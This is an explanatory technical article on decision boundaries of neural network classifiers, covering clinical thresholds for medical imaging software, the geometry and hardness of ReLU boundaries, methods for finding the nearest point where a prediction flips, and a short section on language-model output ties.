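# Decision Boundaries in Input Space as a Tool for Understanding Classifiers, Including Medical Ones

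## Classifiers, decision regions and decision boundaries

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a chest X-ray or a row of blood-test results, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tuberculosis" and "no tuberculosis". Neural networks usually compute one number for each class, called the class score (or logit), and choose the class with the highest score. The input is a list of numbers, so it corresponds to a point in the input space, which has one dimension per number. All the points that the classifier assigns to the same class make up a decision region. The decision boundary, or decision surface, is where two decision regions meet.

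*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) states that a classifying network can be described entirely by these boundaries. This holds for the classes the network assigns but not for its confidence in them, a distinction that matters in medical software.

Write f_i(x) for the score of class i on input x. The boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs where

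f_i(x) = f_j(x), and f_i(x) ≥ f_k(x) for every other class k.

*Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) and *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) both define the boundary this way. Paiton and colleagues, among others, leave out the second condition and define the boundary by the tie alone. Under that definition, an input that a skin classifier scores 2 for "mole", 2 for "wart" and 5 for "melanoma" would count as a boundary point, even though it lies well inside the melanoma region and no small change to it will produce either of the other answers.

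*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) instead defines the boundary by behaviour. A point is on the boundary between i and j if an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction from one to the other. The two definitions usually pick out the same points. They differ where two scores touch without crossing, or stay equal over a whole patch, because the scores are tied there but a small change doesn't switch the prediction. The boundary usually has one dimension fewer than the input space, as *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) notes, so it is a line in a plane and a surface in three-dimensional space.

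### A patient with two laboratory values

Take an invented classifier for some disease that uses two laboratory values, a and b, and computes

s = 0.8a + 0.6b − 5.

With two classes, a single number is enough, because s can be the positive class's score minus the negative class's. The two classes tie where s = 0, which is a straight line in the plane of a and b. A patient at (4, 4) has s = 3.2 + 2.4 − 5 = 0.6 and falls on the positive side.

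The distance to the boundary, or margin, is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the predicted class. It depends on how change is measured. The patient is 0.6 units from the boundary in a straight line, or 0.75 if only *a* can change. If both values can change and only the larger change counts, the distance is about 0.43. "Margin" is also used more loosely for the gap between the top two scores, which *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) distinguishes from distance. Here the gap and the straight-line distance are both 0.6, but only because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Multiplying the whole formula by ten would increase the gap to 6 without moving the line or the patient.

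Many classifiers turn the score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), which gives this patient about 0.65. The threshold, or operating point, is the value above which the classifier labels an input positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the boundary is the line s = 0. If the clinic raises the threshold to 0.7, the boundary moves to a parallel line where s is about 0.85, and the same patient is classified as negative. The boundary therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the formula for the score.

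Suppose the developer releases a new version that computes 2s instead of s. No patient's result changes at a threshold of 0.5. But the patient at (4, 4) now has a probability of 0.77, so their result at a threshold of 0.7 is positive again.

### Thresholds in clinical use

Something close to this happened with a commercial tuberculosis detector. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, ran two versions of it on chest X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. At a cut-off of 0.217, the older version flagged 253 of the 280 people whose sputum tested positive and correctly cleared 45.8% of the rest (its specificity). At the same cut-off, the newer version had a specificity of 23.1% and would have sent 36% more people for testing. The newer version ranked patients slightly better overall, but its scores ran higher. Raising its cut-off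 to 0.480 brought detections back to 253, with a specificity of 43.2%.

Changing the X-ray machine can have a similar effect even when the software stays the same. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, looked for the best threshold for one breast-cancer algorithm on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. It was 37 for images from a Siemens machine, 30 for a GE machine and 16 for a Philips machine, compared with 23 for all the images together. At a threshold of 23, the algorithm missed 16 of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Twelve of those were on Philips images, which made up a quarter of all the images. The thresholds for individual machines are rough, since the GE images contained only 21 cancers. The difference in scores is much better supported, because the median scores of 3 on the Philips machine and 10 on the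 Siemens are based on thousands of images.

Where to put the threshold is partly a question of what a clinic can afford. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, describe it as a policy for allocating resources, and cite a tuberculosis project in the Philippines. Raising the threshold there from 0.5 to 0.68 would have increased the share of laboratory tests saved from 25% to 42%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10%. (These are estimates, because most people whom the software cleared never had the laboratory test.)

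A statement like "this model gives most of the space to the healthy class" means little without the threshold. In *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models*, a study from the US Food and Drug Administration, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) addressed this by first choosing thresholds at which false positives and false negatives were about equally frequent, then measuring the regions.

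### From two numbers to 102,400

With two laboratory values, one can draw the entire input space on a sheet of paper. Burgon and colleagues worked with chest X-rays of 320 × 320 pixels. A grey image of that size is a list of 102,400 numbers, or one point in a space of 102,400 dimensions. Paiton and colleagues point out that flattening such a space onto a page distorts distances and can put points that are far apart in the same spot. Checking every point is also infeasible, because even if each pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible images would have more than 30,000 digits.

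Almost all of those images would look like static. Realistic images fill only a tiny part of input space, usually called the data manifold. The word "manifold" reflects the hypothesis that realistic images lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. In *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning*, Konz, Gu and colleagues (2022) estimated the number of dimensions from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a flat sheet, and in general the growth rate reveals the dimension. They got about 20 for a set of chest X-rays, 13 for knee X-rays and 14 for X-rays of bones and joints, compared with 43 for ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The method assumes that images are spread fairly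 evenly within each small neighbourhood, so the figure of 20 is approximate, but the dimension is clearly far below 102,400.

From a given chest X-ray, roughly 20 independent directions lead to other plausible chest X-rays, and more than 102,000 lead away from anything a scanner would produce. A search for the nearest boundary can move in any of these directions, so it often finds an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that a person may see no difference, but on which the classifier changes its answer. Training also does little to shape the boundary far from the data. Burgon and colleagues describe the decision space as highly structured near the data manifold and unstructured elsewhere, so a claim about the boundary can be correct but apply only to a region that contains no real patient's X-ray.

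Having fewer dimensions does not make medical images easier to classify, because the most similar healthy and diseased scans are much closer together than the most similar photographs of, say, cats and trucks. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, measured this using label sharpness, which for two classes is one divided by the distance between the closest pair of images with different labels. It was typically about 2.5 times as high in seven radiology datasets as in four datasets of ordinary images. A small tumour changes the label of a breast scan but changes few of its pixels. Any correct boundary has to pass through the narrow gap between the closest healthy and diseased scans, and models trained on datasets with higher label sharpness were easier to fool with adversarial examples.

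### The boundary in the last hidden layer

A neural network transforms its input through a series of layers. The last hidden layer produces a list of numbers, called features, and each class score is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. The points where two scores tie therefore form a flat surface in feature space, and *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) describes the regions there as cells with flat walls. The earlier layers bend and fold the input, so the same boundary can have a complicated shape in input space.

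Yousefzadeh compared pixel space with the 64-dimensional feature space of the last hidden layer in a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Boundaries in the feature space are flat, so the distance to the nearest one can be computed exactly. In that space, the first test image, a cat, was 2.55 units from its nearest boundary (with "bird") but only 0.51 units from the nearest weighted average of training images. The training data were nearer than the boundary for 78% of test images. In pixel space, by contrast, images are usually very close to a boundary and far from averages of training images.

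Straight lines in pixel space do not stay straight in feature space either. A direct path between two cat pictures became strongly curved. When Yousefzadeh searched for an image that maps to the boundary point nearest a cat picture in feature space, the result looked very different from the original picture.

A large distance from the boundary in the hidden layer therefore does not protect an image against small changes to its pixels. Another test image was 2.49 units from the boundary in feature space, and its adversarial version was 0.0001 units from it. These measurements come from one network and one dataset. The numbers would differ elsewhere, but the two spaces would still have different units, so a distance in one cannot be inferred from a distance in the other alone. When authors write "the decision boundary" without qualification, they usually mean the one in input space.

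### The model's boundary, the best boundary and the doctor's

Training produces one particular boundary, which is not guaranteed to match the true one. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) usefully gives the two boundaries separate symbols.

In medicine, even the best possible boundary misclassifies some patients. Suppose that of every 100 patients with laboratory values (4, 4), 55 have the disease. The best answer from those two values alone is "positive", which is wrong for the other 45. A rule that picks the most probable class at every point is a Bayes classifier, and no other rule using the same inputs makes fewer errors on average. So when a patient lies close to a model's boundary, the case may be ambiguous or the model's boundary may be in the wrong place, and the distance alone doesn't show which.

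A classifier that agrees with the true labels wherever data occur can still have adversarial examples in parts of the input space that the data leave empty (*Mathematical theory of deep learning*, 2024). For images, nearly all of the input space is empty.

Doctors also have decision boundaries, which differ from one doctor to another. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from US veterans' hospitals, where patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random. Moving a patient from a radiologist who seldom diagnoses pneumonia (the 10th percentile) to one who often does (the 90th) raised the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more, so they must differ in skill as well as in threshold. If only their thresholds differed, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer.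 Chan, Gentzkow and Yu also estimated that the average radiologist treats a missed pneumonia as about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A radiologist with those weights and accurate probabilities should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above 13%, well below the 50% threshold that software often uses by default.

Clinicians can differ widely even when they read identical images, so there is no single clinician's decision boundary to compare a model's with. In *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?*, ten clinicians read the same 128 scans. Judged against a radiologist's reading, individual clinicians detected 62% to 94% of the pneumonias and correctly ruled out pneumonia in 30% to 89% of the other patients.

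### What people hope to learn from the boundary

One hope is that decision boundaries can help explain individual predictions. The patient at (4, 4) is positive at a threshold of 0.5, but would be negative if a were a little more than 0.75 lower. This explains the prediction in concrete terms, although it describes the formula and not the disease. Another hope is to measure how fragile a prediction is. Measurement error is much more likely to change the prediction for a patient 0.6 units from the line than for one 5 units away.

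A classifier's behavior is hardest to predict for unfamiliar patients. Burgon and colleagues studied this problem because large and varied sets of medical images are difficult to collect, so a model is often used on patients unlike any in its test set. The two-value classifier shows the danger. For a patient at (0, 40), far beyond anything in its data, it returns s = 19, a probability of almost exactly 1. That patient is also 19 units from the boundary, which looks very safe by the fragility measure.

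To study these questions, researchers prove theorems about boundaries, compute boundaries exactly, search for the boundary point closest to a given input, and measure distances and curvature around real images. They also draw planes through sets of images, run medical classifiers on blends of patients' scans, and generate realistic images that change the classifier's diagnosis.

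## What theory and exact computation show about boundaries

Most neural networks that classify images consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so relu(u) = max(0, u). *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) describes the ReLU as the most commonly used activation function, the rule that turns a unit's sum into its output. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so mathematicians can prove theorems about its shape and, within limits, compute it exactly.

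### A boundary made of flat pieces

An invented classifier with two inputs and two ReLUs shows where the pieces come from. Its score is

f(x1, x2) = relu(x1) + relu(x2) − 1,

and it labels an input positive when f is above zero. Each unit is either active (it passes its value on) or inactive (it outputs zero). That gives four combinations, each occupying a quarter of the plane.

| Part of the plane | f simplifies to | Boundary there |
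|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 both positive | x1 + x2 − 1 | the line x1 + x2 = 1 |
| x1 positive, x2 negative | x1 − 1 | the line x1 = 1 |
| x1 negative, x2 positive | x2 − 1 | the line x2 = 1 |
| both negative | −1 | none |

The boundary runs up the line x1 = 1 to (1, 0), goes diagonally to (0, 1), and continues left along x2 = 1 indefinitely.

Larger networks work the same way. The same units are active throughout each flat-sided region, or cell. Inside a cell, active units pass on their weighted sums and inactive units contribute nothing, so every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Two scores tie on a flat surface, unless they are equal throughout the cell. Scores change continuously from one cell to the next, so the flat pieces join at their edges.

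Huchette and colleagues explain that this analysis also covers convolutional networks, which are a special case, and residual networks, because extra units can reproduce their shortcuts between layers. The softmax step that turns the final scores into probabilities is curved, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not move the points where the top two tie. Transformers, the architecture behind language models and some image classifiers, also use softmax inside their layers, so their boundaries can curve.

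The number of cells can grow very quickly with the number of inputs and layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit that grows like n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n units. One hidden layer of 100 units can cut a plane into at most 5,051 cells, but a 20-dimensional space into more than 10^20.

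### Connected and unbounded regions

Some decision regions should be in two pieces. For example, a patient's potassium can be dangerously high or dangerously low, with the normal range in between. But some network architectures guarantee connected decision regions whatever the weights. A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path that stays inside it.

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region is connected if the network meets three conditions. No layer may be wider than the one before it, starting from the input. Every weight matrix must have full rank, so a layer loses no more information than its width makes unavoidable. The activation function must be continuous, always increasing and able to output any number. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative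 values by a small number such as 0.1, meets this last condition, but the ordinary ReLU does not because it never outputs a negative number.

Working backwards from the output shows why. In the last hidden layer, each class's region is an intersection of half-spaces, which is always connected. The region stays connected when we undo a layer of leaky ReLUs or a full-rank matrix whose output has no more dimensions than its input. Repeating these steps back to the first layer gives a connected region in input space.

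The guarantee can be worth little in a clinic. Suppose a classifier takes a patient's potassium, x1, as a deviation from normal, along with some other laboratory value, x2, and computes

f = leaky(x1 + 0.001·x2) + leaky(−x1 + 0.001·x2) − 1.

This network meets all three conditions. When x2 is near zero, it flags patients whose x1 is above about 1.1 or below about −1.1. These two parts of the flagged region are connected only through inputs where x2 is above 500. If no patient has a value that high, the connection has no clinical meaning. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, show that this can happen whenever inputs have a limited range, as pixels do. They also construct a two-input network of ordinary ReLUs with a region that is disconnected even over the whole plane.

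Their main theorem does apply to ordinary ReLUs, and to any continuous activation function that always increases or always decreases. If no layer has more units than the network has inputs, every separate piece of every decision region extends to infinity. Such a network cannot learn that two laboratory values are normal inside a closed zone and abnormal everywhere around it. In the two-unit example above, both regions extend to infinity. Adding a third unit, relu(−x1 − x2), to the score turns the negative region into a hexagon around the origin, so one more unit than the number of inputs is enough to create a bounded region here.

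Beise and Dias Da Cruz (2020), in *Topological properties of basins of attraction*, derived a related limit for narrow networks that output a single score and use an activation function that never decreases. Over any bounded set of inputs, the highest and lowest scores occur at the set's edge. Such a network therefore cannot give its highest risk score only to patients with moderate values on every input.

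Beise and colleagues tested the width limit by training ReLU networks to separate an inner sphere from an outer one in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. No network with layers only as wide as the input classified every test point correctly. But on three standard sets of small images (digits, clothing and letters), networks much narrower than the number of pixels learned to classify every training image correctly. Separating those classes evidently did not require enclosing one inside another in pixel space.

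Few medical image classifiers meet the conditions of either theorem. A common first layer in the ResNet family applies 64 filters at half the resolution, which turns the 102,400 pixels of a 320 × 320 X-ray into about 1.6 million numbers, so the layer is 16 times as wide as the input. Small networks for laboratory results are more likely to meet the conditions. If one has 30 inputs and full-rank hidden layers of 20 and 10 leaky ReLUs, its decision regions must be connected. With ordinary ReLUs, the theorems guarantee only that the regions are unbounded, and with a first hidden layer of 64 units, neither theorem applies. The regions may still be connected, and researchers have found paths between images of the same class in large photograph classifiers.

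### Computing the exact boundary in a slice

The theorems cover whole families of networks. For a single trained network, *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes every cell and the exact boundary within a two-dimensional slice of input space, such as part of the plane through three chosen images.

Each first-layer unit that switches on or off within the slice does so along a straight line. The program finds where these lines cross and which polygons they enclose. Within one polygon the first layer is linear, so the second-layer units also switch along straight lines, and the program cuts the polygon along them. It repeats this layer by layer, then draws the line in each final polygon where the class scores tie. Apart from rounding error, the result is exact, so it includes thin regions that sampling could miss.

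The amount of computation is moderate in two dimensions, where n lines create at most on the order of n² polygonal cells. On a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, computing about 132,000 cells for a one-layer network with 1,000 units and 8,002 inputs took 134 seconds. Computing 1,000 cells for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, took about seven minutes. Humayun and colleagues replaced the max-pooling layers in their VGG networks, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, with simpler operations. The theory covers max-pooling, but the VGG results are exact only for the modified networks.

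Every point on a plane through three images is a weighted blend of the three, so points on the boundary can be viewed as images. For a network trained on clothing, the images on the boundary between tops and trousers had features of both. For a network trained on handwritten digits, some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place.

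A two-dimensional slice through the input space of a 320 × 320 X-ray leaves out 102,398 dimensions, and the nearest part of the boundary is probably in one of those directions. In the two-unit example, a search from (0.5, −0.1) along the horizontal line finds the boundary 0.5 away, at x1 = 1, but the closest boundary point is (0.8, 0.2), which is in the neighbouring cell and 0.42 away. A slice through an input can overstate the input's distance to the boundary but never understate it. It can also make a connected region look disconnected, as a slice through the potassium classifier at x2 = 0 would.

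Humayun and colleagues tested whether the direction of the slice matters, using 20 random orientations around each of five training images. Average cell size varied much less between slices than cell size varied within a slice. A single slice may therefore be enough to estimate how finely a network divides the space around an image, but this is not evidence that the decision boundary is equally far away in every direction.

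### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

Finding the nearest boundary point in the two-unit example means checking three flat pieces. In a large network, the nearest piece could be in any of a vast number of cells, and every known method can require an enormous search in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) is usually cited for the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

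The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact construction. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause becomes four ReLUs. Three add 1/3 for every true term in the clause, and the fourth subtracts any excess, so a clause adds exactly 1/3 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. With m clauses, the score reaches m/3 if the puzzle has a solution and is at most (m − 1)/3 if it doesn't. Fractional inputs cannot give a higher score, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers it.

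With the threshold between those two values, the network classifies the point where every input is 1/2 as negative. The distance from that point to the boundary, measured as the largest change to any single input, is less than 1/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast program for computing exact distances would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

Even approximating the distance to the boundary is hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) measures distance as the sum of the changes to all inputs. It shows that, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true distance, where n is the number of units in the network. For 10,000 units, that factor is about 9.

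Reducing the number of inputs has limited benefit. Froese and colleagues studied an even simpler question, whether a network's score is positive anywhere, and showed that checking the cells one by one is close to the best possible method, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT. Chest X-rays may vary in only about 20 independent directions, but a 20-dimensional space can already contain far too many cells to check. Narrowing the layers doesn't solve the problem either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the problem becomes hard at roughly the width where networks can first approximate any continuous function, which is barely above the number of inputs.

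These results all concern the hardest cases. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) presents its result as a proof that hard weights exist. Soltanalian shows that small random changes to the weights do not eliminate all the hard cases, but does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Some networks can be analysed in practice. Katz and colleagues' solver analysed prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions that were about ten times larger than the networks earlier methods could handle.

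For larger networks, researchers often compute bounds on the distance from an input to the decision boundary instead of the exact distance. If a program proves that every input within some radius gets the same class, the distance is at least that radius. The size of the change that produces an adversarial example is an upper bound on the distance.

### Boundaries of language models

A language model writes text instead of choosing from a short list of classes, and nobody can change its input by an arbitrarily small amount. *Decision Potential Surface* extends the definition by treating every possible output text as a class. For one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen-3, the number of classes has about 169,790 digits. A prompt is on the boundary if its two most probable outputs are equally probable. The paper measures how close a prompt x is to such a tie with

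Φ(x) = (log P(y1 | x) − log P(y2 | x))²,

where y1 and y2 are the most probable output and the runner-up. If their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, Φ is about 0.48, and at a tie it is zero. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so an exact tie may never occur. Low values of Φ are therefore more useful in practice than the boundary itself.

Listing every output is impossible, so the method draws K outputs at random from the model and compares the two most probable ones in the sample. This gives the right answer if the sample contains the model's two most probable outputs overall. An output with a probability of 1% will almost certainly appear in 1,000 draws, but one with a probability of one in a million will be absent 99.9% of the time. Any single long answer can easily be that improbable. The paper describes this problem and proposes analysing one token (a word or part of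 a word) at a time instead, which makes the model an ordinary classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary.

The true values are unknown, so the experiments measured error against a reference of 20,000 draws. With 10,000 draws, the error was below 64 at 90% confidence. This guarantee is loose, because for a prompt exactly on the boundary, an error of 64 would make the top output look about 3,000 times as probable as the runner-up.

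Even an accurate value can mislead, because two wordings of the same diagnosis count as different classes unless the user filters them. A near-tie may therefore not reflect doubt about the patient. The paper also compares models on harmful requests before and after safety training. It finds a flatter surface after training and interprets the low areas as favouring refusal. But a low Φ only means that two outputs were close in probability, and one would have to read them to know whether they were refusals.

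### From an architecture to one trained model

A proof that an architecture cannot produce a certain kind of boundary holds for every setting of the weights. For example, if a network with 30 inputs has no layer wider than 30, no amount of training data will make it enclose a normal range on all sides. A proof that suitable weights exist is less useful, because training may not find them. In the sphere experiment, some networks in 8 and 20 dimensions had the extra unit they needed but never separated the spheres perfectly in 100 training runs.

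Claims about a particular trained model require a check of that model, and a complete check is rarely possible. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* examines whether a network split into smaller parts still behaves like the original near the decision boundary. The paper concludes that verifying this everywhere is infeasible, and instead searches for counterexamples among inputs whose top two scores nearly tie. This search can disprove the claim by finding a counterexample, but finding none does not prove it.

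The theorems on connected and unbounded regions also have no bearing on whether a model's diagnoses are correct. Reversing the sign of a two-class network's final score swaps every diagnosis but leaves the architecture and the boundary unchanged.

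## Finding the closest point where the prediction changes

The closest boundary point, or flip point, is the point on the decision boundary nearest to a given input. It shows how far the input is from a different prediction and which changes to the input would produce that prediction. Computing the exact distance to the boundary is impractical for large networks, but a program can search for a nearby point where the prediction changes.

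Finding it is an optimisation problem. If x is an input in class i, and j is another class, the task is to find the point x̂ that

minimises ‖x̂ − x‖, subject to f_i(x̂) = f_j(x̂) and f_k(x̂) ≤ f_i(x̂) for every other class k.

Here ‖x̂ − x‖ is the distance between the two points. A ten-class network needs nine such searches, one for each alternative class, and the nearest of the nine results is the closest boundary point. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) add further constraints where the data require them, such as keeping pixels within their valid range or allowing a person exactly one marital status.

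For the patient at (4, 4), whose score is s = 0.8a + 0.6b − 5 = 0.6, the closest point where the prediction changes can be calculated without a search. The score falls fastest in the direction (−0.8, −0.6), dropping by 1 per unit of distance, so moving 0.6 units that way leads to (3.52, 3.64), where s = 0. In a neural network, the direction of steepest descent changes from place to place, so the program has to search step by step, recalculating the direction as it goes.

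### Three ways to search

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as linear for one step at a time. At the current point, their program computes each class's score and its gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each input. It then estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class k as

|f_k(x) − f_i(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖,

which is the gap between the two scores divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can close. The program moves to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recomputes everything there, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

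For a linear classifier, DeepFool's first step lands exactly on the closest boundary point, but for a network it may not. In the two-unit ReLU classifier, the second unit is inactive at (0.5, −0.1), so the score there depends only on the first input. DeepFool therefore moves horizontally to a boundary point 0.5 away, although the closest one is 0.42 away.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary instead give the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser, which minimises the distance while keeping the two scores equal. If this fails, they change the network's last-layer constants and the steepness of its activation functions until the input itself lies on the boundary. They then restore the original network in stages, usually no more than ten, starting each new search from the previous answer. On a 2017 laptop, a search took under a second for small images and about five seconds for records that mix numbers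 with categories.

Bisection is the simplest method, and it needs only the classifier's predictions. It starts with two inputs in different classes, tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different predictions, and repeats. The first midpoint between the patient at (4, 4) and a negative patient at (2, 4) is (3, 4), which is negative. The next, (3.5, 4), is positive. The third, (3.25, 4), is exactly on the boundary, 0.75 units from the first patient.

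With more than two classes, a midpoint can land in a third class, and bisection then fails to find the boundary between the original two. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) presents DeepDIG, a method designed to avoid this. It uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. One turns an image of class A into a similar image that the classifier puts in class B. A second turns that result back into an image that the classifier puts in class A. The two generated images are usually close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and DeepDIG bisects between them until the two class probabilities differ by less than 0.0001.

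DeepDIG succeeded for 70.6% of pairs on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When Karimi and colleagues instead bisected between random training images of an automobile and a bird, they succeeded for 12.1% of pairs. That approach also tended to produce images of two superimposed objects. DeepDIG's images looked more like real ones, although on CIFAR-10 they lost their colours. DeepDIG is better suited to collecting realistic boundary points than to measuring distance, because its autoencoders may move an image further than necessary.

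### Why the results are upper bounds

When one of these methods succeeds, it returns a point where the prediction changes or ties. The true distance to the boundary is therefore at most the distance to that point, but it may be smaller. DeepFool follows the local gradient, which may lead to a part of the boundary that isn't the closest, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. An optimiser can settle on a local optimum and miss a closer point elsewhere. Bisection searches along only one line, so it can miss closer points in other directions.

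An upper bound can also be very loose. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers to summarise each image. For one image, they tried a common method of making adversarial examples, which searches within a fixed radius, here 0.5, for the image the network most confidently classifies as a plane. It returned an image 0.494 away, nearly the full radius, while their own search found a boundary point at 0.178. The two directions were only 12.7 degrees apart, and the path to the more distant image had crossed the boundary long before reaching it. For another image, whose nearest known boundary point was 2.14 away, a search within 0.5 would have found nothing.

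They also ran several optimisers on the same problems. The optimisers almost always found the same point, and one type found a closer point than the others in fewer than 5% of images. This makes it unlikely that a much closer point exists for that network, but an X-ray classifier with 102,400 inputs has far more places where an optimiser can get stuck.

### When a linear approximation misleads

Reporting DeepFool's first estimate as the distance, without checking where the prediction changes, takes less computation. However, this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance. In the ship-and-plane network, it was about half the distance to the closest boundary point for images within 0.01 of the boundary. For more distant images, it was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more.

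Following the same direction until the prediction changed worked much better. The boundary point found this way was on average only 1.06 times as far away as the closest one. But for 7% of images, the path left the valid pixel range before it reached a boundary.

The direction was less reliable, and it tended to deviate more from the direction to the closest boundary point as distance grew. A small error in distance can come with a fairly large error in direction. If the boundary is flat, a path 19 degrees away from the shortest one is only 6% longer. The error in direction hardly matters for judging how fragile a prediction is, but it can matter for working out which inputs to change.

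Yousefzadeh and O'Leary take these results as evidence against explanations that assume a flat boundary near the input. The best-known method of this kind, LIME, makes random changes to an input and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Their experiments tested gradients, not LIME, so they show that the assumption can fail but don't measure how often LIME's explanations are wrong.

A bad distance estimate does not prove that the boundary is curved either. The two-value classifier has a straight boundary, but its probability levels off far from the line. For a patient with s = 5, a linear approximation to the probability puts the boundary 74 units away, but it is actually 5 units away. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found stronger evidence of a curved boundary by drawing lines between pairs of boundary points. If the boundary were flat, the scores would stay tied along each line, but they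 did not stay tied in the examples plotted.

### The explanation depends on the units

The closest boundary point for the patient at (4, 4) suggests a simple explanation: the result would be negative if a were 0.48 lower and b were 0.36 lower. Now suppose the laboratory starts to record b in units ten times smaller, as if switching from centimetres to millimetres. The patient's values become (4, 40), and the same classifier becomes

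s = 0.8a + 0.06b − 5.

No patient's score or diagnosis changes, but the closest boundary point is now about (3.25, 39.94), at a distance of 0.75. Almost the whole change is in a, and the explanation becomes "a is too high". If the laboratory had changed the units of a instead, the smallest change would have been almost entirely in b.

This happens because the distance treats one unit of a as equal to one unit of b. After the switch, lowering b by the same real amount counts as ten times as far, so the search avoids it. Both explanations are correct about the classifier, but they are based on slightly different definitions of a small change.

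Dividing every value by its standard deviation, the usual measure of how much it varies between patients, removes the dependence on units but makes the explanation for one patient depend on the other patients. Suppose a has a standard deviation of 1, and changes are reported in the original units. In a hospital where b has a standard deviation of 2, the closest change for this patient lowers a by 0.23 and b by 0.69. In a hospital where b has a standard deviation of 0.5, the closest change for the same patient and model lowers a by 0.66 and b by 0.12.

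A better scale might reflect measurement error, or how hard each value is to change through treatment. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary leave that choice to people who know the field. This is sensible, but it means that we cannot identify the most important input from the mathematics alone.

### Distance as a sign of error

A patient near the boundary seems more likely to be misdiagnosed than one far from it. The classifier's probability is supposed to indicate this risk too. In a linear classifier with two classes, distance and probability both depend only on the size of s, so they rank patients in the same order. Distance can add information only when the network is nonlinear.

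Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared the two measures on the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, which describes 569 breast masses. Each has 30 measurements taken from a digitised image of cells drawn out with a fine needle. They trained a 12-layer network on 80% of the cases, and it correctly classified all of those and 94.7% of the rest.

The average distance to the closest boundary point was 0.022 for the test cases that the network got wrong and 0.103 for those it got right. A clinician would have had little warning of the mistakes from the softmax probabilities alone, which averaged more than 99% for both right and wrong answers and were at least 97.4% for every mistake.

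However, there were only about six mistakes, since a fifth of 569 is about 114 cases and accuracy was 94.7%. The comparison also rests mainly on averages. If many correctly classified cases lay within 0.022 of the boundary, a warning based on distance would produce many false alarms. Predicted probabilities can be far too high overall and still be lowest for the doubtful cases. A fairer test would rank all the patients from most to least doubtful by each measure and count the errors near the top of each list.

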